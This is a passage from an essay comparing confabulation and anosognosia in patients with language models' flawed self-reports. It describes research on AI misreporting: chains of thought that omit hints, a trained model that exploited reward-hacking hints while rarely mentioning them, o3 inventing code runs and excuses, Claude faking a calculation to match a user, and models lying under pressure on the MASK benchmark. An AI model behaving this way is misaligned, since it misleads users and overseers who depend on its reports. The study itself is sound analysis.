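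After repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It became more cautious in general but no better at telling which problems it could solve.

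Barkan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than implicit awareness for why Claude's decisions changed much more than its stated estimates. The models' decisions mostly followed a consistent rule of accepting a contract only when the estimate was above some threshold. If many estimates are just above the threshold, a small drop will turn many acceptances into refusals. The models therefore mostly acted in line with their estimates, whereas a patient who denies being paralysed but stays in bed is acting against what she says.

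Experience during a task didn't reliably help either. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of a software repair. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern on harder tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which tasks it would solve.

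### Anosognosia or miscalibration?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The models are miscalibrated by this standard, and for the coding results, the term "anosognosia" adds only the suggestion of an illness to that description.

Overconfidence is not in itself a sign of damage. Healthy people are often overconfident, and Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison on trivia and drawings in which models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better. Miscalibration can also be corrected without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a simple curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's stated estimates into more realistic ones, which nearly eliminated the average calibration error, reducing it to 0.01. Correcting a patient's reports in this way would not cure her unawareness.

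The agents were also overconfident when they assessed repairs by other companies' models. GPT gave its own repairs an extra 23 points, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. The models seem to have difficulty judging code whoever wrote it, whereas some patients with anosognosia judge paralysis better from another person's point of view.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) make a closer comparison in *Anosognosia in LLMs* by introducing a known impairment. They quantized four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but can make a model's answers worse. They then asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. None of the models could answer reliably. Showing a model a sample of its own writing, as a counterpart to the video treatment, made no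 consistent difference.

However, the models' hidden states did contain this information. After the first quantized layer, a simple classifier could use them to tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, where guessing would score 33%. From the text alone, accuracy stayed below 40%. Seeing its own writing didn't help a model because the text gave little sign of quantization, whereas a video clearly shows that an arm isn't moving.

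The sentence experiment suggested implicit awareness because a patient's own responses changed. The classifier shows only that an outside observer with labelled examples can detect a difference. Training also failed to produce a general awareness of quantization. After Izawa and colleagues added a small set of trained weights, the models' answers about their bit-width were perfect for the quantization method used in training, but with unfamiliar methods the 8-bit versions answered that they were 16-bit. Training had linked particular internal patterns to particular answers, which is a more extreme version of the patient learning what the examiner wants to hear.

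Another difference, which Izawa and colleagues point out, is that patients lose an ability to monitor themselves, while language models probably never developed the ability to monitor themselves for quantization. Nguyen and colleagues found that models contain information about which questions are unanswerable but do not use it when deciding whether to answer. This may be a closer match for implicit awareness, although it concerns uncertainty about a question rather than unawareness of an impairment.

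"Anosognosia" may be the wrong word when a model registers a fault. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes groups of cooperating agents that recognised a contradiction in their material but delivered a report that showed no sign of it. The paper compares this to anosodiaphoria, in which a patient admits being paralysed but seems unconcerned. It doesn't claim that models have feelings, and its transcripts don't establish why the agents failed to report the problem.

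"Anosognosia" would be a more informative term than "miscalibrated" if an impaired model kept predicting its old level of success while some other part of its behaviour reflected the loss. Izawa and colleagues came close to testing this, but they asked the models about bits, not about how well they could still perform tasks. A better test would be to quantize a model until it fails at tasks it used to manage, then compare its predicted success with whether it checks its work or asks for help more often.

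## Split-brain patients and invented reasons

A split-brain patient can usually move both hands well enough but may give a false reason for what one of them has just done, whereas a patient with anosognosia is wrong about what her body can do. The split-brain patient's false reasons are unusually easy to study because the experimenter chooses which picture each hemisphere receives, and so knows what information the speaking hemisphere lacked.

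### The claw and the shovel

Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. An experimenter can send a picture to only one hemisphere by asking the patient to stare at a dot and briefly flashing the picture to one side of it. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used flashes of 100 to 150 milliseconds, which end before the eyes can move.

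In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this method to find out how a patient would explain an action that the speaking hemisphere hadn't chosen. Gazzaniga describes the trial in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998):

1. The left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right hemisphere received a snow scene.
2. The patient looked at a set of cards and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen.
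3. His right hand chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow.
4. The experimenters asked him why his left hand was pointing to the shovel.

The patient began his answer with "Oh, that's simple", according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014). He said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

His reason for choosing the chicken is fine, but his reason for choosing the shovel is very likely wrong. The right hemisphere made that choice, and it had received the snow scene, not the claw. The left hand easily finds the card that matches whatever picture the right hemisphere has received, so the snow explains the choice much better than the dirty shed does. A single trial can't completely exclude the shed explanation, because the cards were in plain view and the right hemisphere could have noticed the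 chicken card and thought of dirty sheds.

The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw, the chicken card under one hand and the shovel card under the other, and a chicken shed connects all three. If the right hemisphere had been shown a picture of a sandcastle, the left hand might still have chosen the shovel, and the patient would presumably have told the same story about the shed. His explanation fitted what he could see but didn't depend on what had caused the choice.

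The patient was P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976. He was an odd person to base a general theory on. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his right hemisphere had more language than any other split-brain patient's, and that he showed what is possible rather than what is typical. His right hemisphere couldn't speak, but it could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters. When they asked it what job he would pick, he spelled out "automobile race", mostly with his left hand. When they asked him aloud, he said he wanted to be a draftsman. His right hemisphere may therefore have been able to spell out the real reason for the shovel if someone had asked it.

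### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga's "interpreter" is a mechanism in the left hemisphere that looks for explanations of events, including the person's own actions. He thinks it is useful because looking for the cause of an event can help a person cope better if it happens again. But the interpreter keeps looking even when there is no explanation to find.

One piece of evidence comes from a guessing game devised by George Wolford. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right 80% of the time. People instead try to work out the sequence, and are right only 68% of the time. That is what you would expect of someone who guesses "top" on a random 80% of trials:

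0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

According to Scientific American, the right hemispheres of split-brain patients adopt the better strategy, as rats do, while the left hemispheres look for a pattern. Patients always have a theory when asked to explain what they are doing. In memory tests, the left hemisphere also reports many things that were not there, while the right is more accurate.

Good evidence shows that split-brain patients explain actions whose causes they can't know. It's harder to show that a special mechanism in the left hemisphere is responsible, because usually only that hemisphere can answer a "why" question. The guessing game partly avoids this problem because patients can respond without speaking, by pressing a button, but it tests whether they look for patterns rather than whether they invent reasons. J.W., a patient who began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after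 surgery, offered a better test. If he had also invented reasons when speaking from that hemisphere, the habit would seem to accompany speech from either hemisphere.

P.S.'s explanation of the shovel is nevertheless a better example of gap-filling than most of the memory cases. Moscovitch could object that HW's answer of four months filled no gap, but P.S. certainly had a gap to fill, because the experimenters had created it.

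### What the hemispheres still share

The usual description of split-brain patients, in which no information passes between the two halves of the brain, is too simple. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews decades of work on a small group of patients who had different operations. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some patients, but in others they also cut the smaller connections between the hemispheres.

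Most of these patients can't say whether a shape on the left matches a shape on the right. But they can report a flash of light and its location anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand. They can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet. A patient who says he saw "nothing" on the left may therefore mean that he saw something he couldn't identify. In one patient, accuracy depended on which side a picture appeared, but not on whether he answered with his left hand, right hand or voice. This is hard to reconcile with the classic account, in which patients can identify a picture on the left with their left hand but not in speech.

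de Haan and colleagues discuss three ways in which information or control might cross:

- Surgery spares many connections below the cortex, and these may carry some information.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, though probably not enough to guide the fingers.
- One hemisphere may give the other a cue through behaviour, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face.

Even experienced researchers can misjudge what information passes between a split-brain patient's hemispheres. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. When they tried "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. The hemispheres had taken turns drawing their own words, which were combined only on the paper.

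The way a patient approaches a task may also matter. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports that when a patient known as DDC had to compare shapes deliberately, his processing seemed unified across the visual field, although his automatic processing seemed split. This result comes from one patient, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from quick answers to briefly flashed stimuli.

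Information sharing between the hemispheres does not make P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed correct. His left hemisphere may have had some faint information about the picture on the other side, but his answer contained nothing about snow. The sharing matters more for the philosophical claim that the operation creates two separate minds, for which de Haan and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient. It also means that a wrong reason may sometimes come from trouble putting partial information into words.

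Tests of newer patients suggest that very little tissue is needed to prevent disconnection. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. They expected BT to combine visual information but to fail tests of touch and language. The other three patients showed disconnection, but BT showed none on any test. Brain imaging by Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, is consistent with this result. BT was first tested nearly six years after surgery, so his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining tissue.

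The bedside tests involved counting fingers, locating touches, naming objects by feel, copying patterns and making gestures, but not explaining a choice. They therefore test the disconnection that the shovel trial relied on, but don't show how often a fully disconnected patient would invent a reason rather than say he didn't know.

### Wrong reasons without brain damage

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports several experiments, including one in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, though nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

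In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the pairs, this prompting doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. People explained their choices by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

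These reasons are sensible, and some may be partly true. The best-known detergent probably does come to mind more easily. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often arrive at such reasons by applying a widely shared theory about what normally leads to that kind of choice, without observing what influenced them. In several of the studies they reviewed, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. This is evidence that the participants weren't drawing on much private information.

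Johansson, Hall and colleagues made the mismatch more obvious in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they reported only afterwards, and this failure to notice is called choice blindness.

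Some of their reasons, such as a nice smile, would have fitted either face and so could have been true of the original choice, but others could not. One man, describing the photograph in his hand, explained that he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

The missing information differs in the two experiments. The people choosing stockings could see where each pair lay, but could not observe how position affected their judgement. The people choosing faces had seen the face they preferred a few seconds earlier, but mostly failed to compare it with the one they were given. P.S. lacked the picture itself. So an intact connection between the hemispheres doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and an invented reason is not by itself a sign of brain damage.

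### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses two routes at once. One estimates that the total is around 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The sum was right, but the model had described the method taught in schools, not the one it used.

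Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It developed the two routes by training on sums, and learned what an explanation of a sum looks like from text written by people. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of the detergent answers. The model gives the explanation a person would write if they knew the question and the answer but had no information about the calculation.

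This is the clearest candidate among the machine cases for missing access to the cause. The model has nothing obvious to gain by hiding how it adds. Still, the tracing shows only that the explanation and the calculation don't match. Information about the two routes might be present when the model writes its explanation but have no effect on it. Surgeons had cut the connection in P.S.'s brain, whereas Claude may never have developed a connection between doing sums and describing how it does them.

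A model can also be wrong about why its actions work in the outside world. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested models on two engineering problems: compiler optimisation (making programs run faster) and choosing the settings for training a network. The rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations where the causes were hard to observe, and 30 points lower where they were easier to observe. The explanations were coherent in both cases.

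These results are sometimes closer to ordinary ignorance than to an invented reason. A person who takes aspirin because her head hurts can be right that it will help but wrong about how it works. She has misunderstood the drug, but not her own reason for taking it. Chacón Sartori can show that a model's explanation of the compiler was wrong without knowing how the model reached its decision, whereas Lindsey and colleagues needed to know how the model did the addition to show that its explanation was wrong.

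### Unmentioned hints

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought that looks like a record of how they reached their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether this record is complete by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others were less innocent, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

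"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" examined cases in which a model changed its answer to the one given in a hint, since the hint had probably caused the change, and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Across all hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

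Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they didn't mention the hint, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Some contained elaborate arguments for an answer that the model had apparently taken from the hint.

Missing access is a weaker explanation here than it was for the addition. The hint is in the prompt, so the model can process it, and the same model mentions it in other cases. But the model may lack information about the hint's influence on its answer. Similarly, the people choosing stockings knew where each pair lay but didn't know that the position affected their choice.

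The models may instead be concealing their use of the hint. Training may reward answers that look independently reasoned, and mentioning a leaked answer could look like admitting to cheating. The two unauthorised-access figures don't settle whether models do this. If models generally concealed improper help, we might expect both R1 and Claude to mention that hint less often than usual. R1 did, but Claude mentioned it more often.

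Chen and colleagues also trained a model in artificial environments that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers marked by a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the environments it mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who relies on the chain of thought to catch cheating. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to hide its use of the hints or only to use them without mentioning them.

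An example from Lindsey and colleagues is more informative because it includes the model's internal calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude couldn't easily work out the cosine. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

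This false account of a calculation makes the user's answer seem correct, so it looks more like concealment than the claim about carrying the 1 does. But the trace doesn't show a separate step in which the model represents the truth and decides to hide it. To establish concealment, researchers would need evidence that the model can identify the hint as the cause, and that it omits the hint more often when disclosing it would count against the model.

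### Actions that never happened

Transluce, a lab that studies AI systems, reported a closer match to secondary confabulation in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). It tested a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

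In another case, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 supplied one that it claimed to have tested with a program, though it had not run any program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a copying mistake. The user then asked for the original number, and the model said it was gone because it had closed the program.

This exchange has the same structure as Henry's account of his adopted children, with a false claim followed by more false claims that protect it. It is a better match than the lawyers' replacement citations because we can see the challenge and the reply. But we can't tell from it whether o3 believed that it owned a laptop, or whether "believed" is the right word.

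Transluce suggested a partial explanation. OpenAI's system discards the model's chain of thought after each answer, so if the user later asks how the model got a result, the model can read the result but not the reasoning that led to it. This makes the case more like that of P.S., whose speaking hemisphere was also asked about something it had no record of.

This would explain why o3 can't accurately describe its earlier reasoning, but not why it describes a laptop instead of saying that it has no record. It also doesn't explain false claims about running code in the first answer, before anything has been discarded. Transluce also considered that training might reward correct answers without penalising false claims about how the model got them. A model trained this way could learn to bluff. The excuses about the lost prime may involve a lack of access to earlier reasoning, but they could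 also be concealment, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

A useful experiment would be to keep the chain of thought in the model's context and ask the same question. If the invented actions disappeared, the missing record would be the likely cause. If the model still claimed to have run a program when the record showed that it hadn't, bluffing would become more plausible.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

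*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports a few cases in which models had some access to their internal states, although the addition case might suggest they have none. Lindsey steered a model by adding the pattern of activity for a concept to its hidden state, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. He could check the answer because he had chosen the concept.

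At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It very rarely claimed to notice one when he hadn't injected anything, so these were not just lucky guesses. In some successful cases, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text in the way that the man with the photograph could infer a reason from the earrings.

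Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier hidden states, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

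The model seems to have compared the word with some trace of what it had been about to say. This is better than having no access, and most of Johansson's participants failed to make a similar check on their photographs. But by changing the trace, Lindsey could make the model accept and justify a choice it hadn't made. In that case, the model was probably not concealing anything, because the evidence available to it pointed to the wrong answer.

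A detection rate of 20% under favourable conditions doesn't make a model's explanations trustworthy. The test also uses single concepts that an experimenter has made unusually strong, whereas to explain an answer, a model would have to report which of many influences made the difference. Later models may be better at naming injected concepts, but that wouldn't show that they can report how they add numbers.

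### An unchecked left hemisphere?

Smith and colleagues propose that a language model is like a left hemisphere without the right one to restrain it. They point out that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere then takes over, they say, and it is more literal and has an unrealistic opinion of itself. They suggest that a human who supervises a model's output can restore the context and judgement that the right hemisphere normally provides. They base their claims about the hemispheres on a book by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and cite no split-brain study.

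The split-brain evidence gives them some support. P.S.'s left hemisphere produced a fluent explanation without the relevant information, much as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. The false reports in memory tests also came mainly from the left hemisphere. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* proposes that the left hemisphere reduces uncertainty by creating explanations, while the right resolves inconsistencies. If so, losing the right hemisphere's contribution could leave more bad explanations uncorrected.

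But the same research contradicts the idea that the right hemisphere supplies the context. In Scientific American, Gazzaniga reports work by Margaret Funnell in which the left hemisphere placed experiences in a larger context and could identify the source of a memory, while the right attended to what things looked like. On this evidence, the right hemisphere's memory is more accurate partly because it interprets less. The right hemisphere is therefore a poor model for a human supervisor who understands the wider situation.

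The left hemisphere can still name what it has seen on its own, and split-brain surgery doesn't seem to impair its problem-solving, so it isn't generally unreliable. P.S. was right about the chicken but wrong about the shovel because his speaking hemisphere had seen only the picture that went with the chicken. Smith and colleagues base their comparison on damage to the right hemisphere, but a split-brain patient's right hemisphere still works. The patient's problem therefore differs from that of someone who denies a paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke.

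The proposal about human supervision has another weakness. The right hemisphere could have corrected the chicken-shed story because it had seen the snow scene. A human supervisor has no comparable knowledge of how a model reached its answer. She can usefully check whether 36 and 59 make 95, or whether a court case exists. But if Claude says it carried the 1 when it didn't, she can't tell that from the text.

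Smith and colleagues also expect systems of several specialised models to provide something like the two hemispheres' division of labour. A second model would help with false explanations only if it had information that the first one lacked. If it was trained on the same textbooks and is given only the same answer, it will probably also accept the schoolbook method as the explanation. A closer counterpart to BT's remaining centimetre of corpus callosum would be a connection that lets the part of a model that writes explanations use information about the calculation. Researchers could test this connection by comparing the model's explanations with traces of its calculations, on problems where the model's actual method differs from the schoolbook one.

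## Whether a confabulated statement is sincere

P.S. was almost certainly wrong about the shovel, but it would be odd to call him a liar. Philosophers who agree usually place confabulation among statements that are unfounded without being dishonest. Applied to HW, who said that he had been married for four months, the argument has five premises:

1. HW asserts that he has been married for four months.
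2. He believes it.
3. He has no adequate grounds for it.
4. He doesn't know that he lacks them.
5. He doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Therefore his statement is unfounded, but it isn't a lie.

These premises resemble Hirstein's conditions, without the requirements that the speaker is confident and should know better. The conclusion doesn't need every premise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying, as saying something you believe to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. On that definition, premise 5 is enough to show that HW isn't lying. But the misprinted timetable involves no deceit either. Only premise 2 makes HW sincere, so it matters most for the comparison with language models.

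Premise 4 separates HW from someone who knows he is guessing. Bortolotti says that reporting something one knows to be untrue or ill-grounded is a form of lying or deceit. This is too strict. A man may believe that his brother will phone tonight, know that he has no good reason to think so, and say it anyway. He deceives his listener only if he pretends to have better grounds.

Even premise 1 can fail, because the same words can answer different questions. Bortolotti imagines three people who choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia thought it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so she is mistaken only about the stockings. Roberto and Swati both chose it because of its position. Roberto confabulates, but Swati takes "why?" as a request for a good reason to choose that pair. She isn't claiming that brightness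 caused her choice, so she can't be insincere about the cause. P.S. may have been more like Swati than Gazzaniga assumed, and only explaining how a shovel could go with a chicken.

### Does the patient believe it?

The best evidence that patients believe their stories is that some act on them. A man who keeps trying to leave the ward for work is doing more than answering an interviewer's question. HW's insistence that he believed in the four months is weaker evidence, because it is another statement from the person whose statements are in doubt.

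Most patients who give false answers don't act on them. This doesn't show that they lack the belief, since a man in hospital would do much the same things whether he had been married for four months or thirty years. A better test would involve a choice that depends on the belief. For example, a researcher could ask HW to choose an anniversary card and see whether he picked one for a first anniversary or a thirtieth.

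Shifting answers are a more serious problem. HW may have briefly believed each thing he said about an earlier marriage and divorce, or he may have produced whatever would answer the question and not rejected it. He kept saying he had been married for four months despite repeated challenges, but he brought up the divorce only when the questions called for something like it. The premise that he believed what he said is therefore more secure for his primary confabulation than for his secondary ones. Even this is hard to judge in a patient with amnesia, who may change his answer because he has forgotten what he believed a few minutes earlier.

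A patient who denies her paralysis may still have registered it. If that is why sentences about disability slow her down, then "my arm is fine" conflicts with information she has. She still isn't lying unless she means to mislead someone. She may hold two conflicting beliefs, or the information may affect her reactions without affecting what she concludes about her arm. Healthy people can be in a similar state. A man may say his finances are fine but leave every letter from the bank unopened, and it isn't obvious that either "sincere" or "insincere" describes him.

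Some patients act on their confabulated stories, which is enough to show that people can sincerely assert things they have no grounds for. But some of the false answers that clinicians call confabulations may not be sincere, such as a defence improvised under questioning or a denial by a patient who partly knows the truth.

### Benefits, costs and excuses

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can benefit the speaker's knowledge as well as her well-being. She accepts that it also has drawbacks. In one of her examples, a company director hires Tim instead of Arya because of a bias she hasn't noticed, and explains that Tim was more confident and had more experience. Both claims are false, so the director is wrong about the candidates as well as about the cause of her decision. The error is smaller if the stated reason happens to be true. Someone who picks a nightgown because of its position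 and says it was softer is wrong about the cause, but the nightgown may be softer.

The benefits are clearest in dementia. Laura, another of Bortolotti's examples, says she worked at the office this morning when she was in hospital. Her story lets her see herself as capable and preserves something true about her earlier life. Henry's adoption story lets him fit a short marriage and four children into one account of himself. Patients who keep telling such stories also keep talking to other people, who may correct them, whereas patients who doubt themselves tend to withdraw.

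Bortolotti thinks healthy people benefit in a similar way. Someone who gives a reason for a choice invites others to question it, and feels more like a person who acts for reasons. She cites research on graduates looking for work. Those who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers. This research supports her view only indirectly, because it concerns the appearance of consistency, not invented reasons. She accepts that "I don't know" can also start a useful conversation, provided the listener takes it to mean that there is an answer to find.

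The social benefits of confabulation depend heavily on the listener. The nursing-home resident whose carers called him a liar and a troublemaker presumably got little good from his stories. Still, if Bortolotti is right, correcting a patient does some harm, and the benefits do not always justify it. Leaving Laura's story alone over lunch may be harmless, but someone has to correct it if she is about to leave for the office.

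Does a speaker's lack of awareness excuse her? That depends on why she is unaware. Bortolotti describes three ways in which the information behind an accurate explanation can be unavailable:

- A shopper has never heard that position affects choices, so she can't take it into account.
- The director learns about implicit bias at a workshop but refuses to believe that she has it, because she thinks of herself as fair.
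- Someone hears about the effect of position and dismisses it as absurd.

Bortolotti uses this classification to explain why people confabulate, but it also helps us decide when to blame them. The shopper has done nothing wrong. The director is sincere, so she isn't lying, but she was careless because she had a good reason to check her judgement and didn't, and Arya lost a job as a result. A patient with severe memory damage is more like the shopper, since no effort would recover the missing information. A company that sells a language model doesn't have this excuse, because its staff know that the model gives false answers, even if the model doesn't detect that they are false.

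### Seven speakers and one false sentence

Suppose that seven people each say "My brother visited me yesterday", and that in every case he didn't.

| Speaker | Believes it? | Adequate grounds? | Knows the grounds are inadequate? | Intends to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly mistaken: slept all day, and a nurse misread the visitors' book | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Liar: wants to give his brother an alibi | No | No | Yes | Yes, about the visit |
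| Guesser: can't remember, but his brother often comes on that day | Leans towards it | No, only weak ones | Yes | Not about the visit, though he may hide that he is guessing |
| Indifferent speaker: wants to seem popular | Perhaps, but it doesn't affect what he says | Usually not | Perhaps, but he doesn't care | Not necessarily about the visit, but about what he is up to |
| Storyteller: performs a monologue | No | None needed | Yes | No |
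| Deluded patient: thinks the doctor who came was his brother in disguise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confabulator: remembers an old visit as yesterday's | Yes, in the clear cases | No | No | No |

These four questions can't distinguish the deluded patient from the confabulator, because the answers are the same for both. The deluded patient did have a visitor but is wrong about who it was, whereas the confabulator has moved an old event to the wrong day. Delusions also tend to be fixed, while a confabulation may change with the next question, but this is a difference of degree. Bortolotti mentions definitions that make resistance to counter-evidence part of confabulation, and HW kept to his claim of four months when the interviewer cited his records.

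The word "confabulation" comes from *fabula*, the Latin for "story", and Bortolotti points out that a confabulation has no more evidence behind it than a piece of fiction. Unlike a storyteller, however, a confabulator presents the story as fact.

The idea of a speaker who is indifferent to the truth comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts and his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter need not misrepresent either, but he conceals his "enterprise". He seems to be telling people how things are when he is really trying to impress them or fill a silence. A confabulator has no such hidden purpose, because she is trying to say what happened. Calling a false statement "bullshit" therefore attributes the opposite attitude towards the truth from calling it "confabulation",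 and a transcript of the statement wouldn't show which attitude the speaker had.

### If language models have beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a model has beliefs into two parts. The first is whether it has internal states that represent the world. The second is whether it has stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief also requires.

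Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the rules or the board. It learned to give mostly legal moves. Researchers then trained probes to tell from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, as the classifiers that detected quantization may have done. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require that the hidden states affect the output, and they cite experiments in which this happens.

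Othello-GPT is also a good answer to the objection that a system trained to predict text can't represent anything else. It was trained only to predict moves, and representing the board apparently helped it do that.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action, finding the behaviour of models in games suggestive of plans and goals but not decisive. Their arguments therefore give stronger support to the claim that models represent the world than to the claim that models believe what they say.

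If models do have beliefs, a false answer is sincere when it matches what the model believes, and not every hallucination will. A model that always repeats the same common misconception resembles the honestly mistaken speaker, because its training text gave it some grounds for the claim. The model that alternated between two targets for sotorasib resembles the guesser, except that it may not register that it is guessing.

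Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy may or may not have been sincere. A researcher could test this by asking Claude in a new conversation who wrote "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". If Claude named Karpathy again, it would be reasonable to call the original answer a sincere error. If it named the real authors, the original answer would conflict with something the model apparently believes, even if nothing in the model aimed to deceive.

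### When a model has no consistent answer

Ren and colleagues built a large test on this kind of comparison. Their benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), contains 1,500 examples, each about a fact that can be checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For most of them, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
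2. They ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief, and they count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. If the neutral answers disagree, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief" and don't count anything the model said under pressure as a lie. They measure accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

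Suppose a model says 9% every time someone asks about the poverty rate, which was actually 11.4%. If it also says 9% under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. If its neutral answers are instead 9%, 11% and 14%, it has no belief that an answer under pressure could contradict. The varying wrong answers that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations would therefore mostly fall outside the test. That is sensible in a test of lying, but it makes the honesty score easy to misread, because the score is the share of examples without a lie.

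| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Evasion, refusal or no belief | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |

The tiny Llama model had the best honesty score of the models tested, but it gave an honest answer to only about one question in seven. It lied rarely at least partly because it had few consistent beliefs to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened but didn't disappear. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

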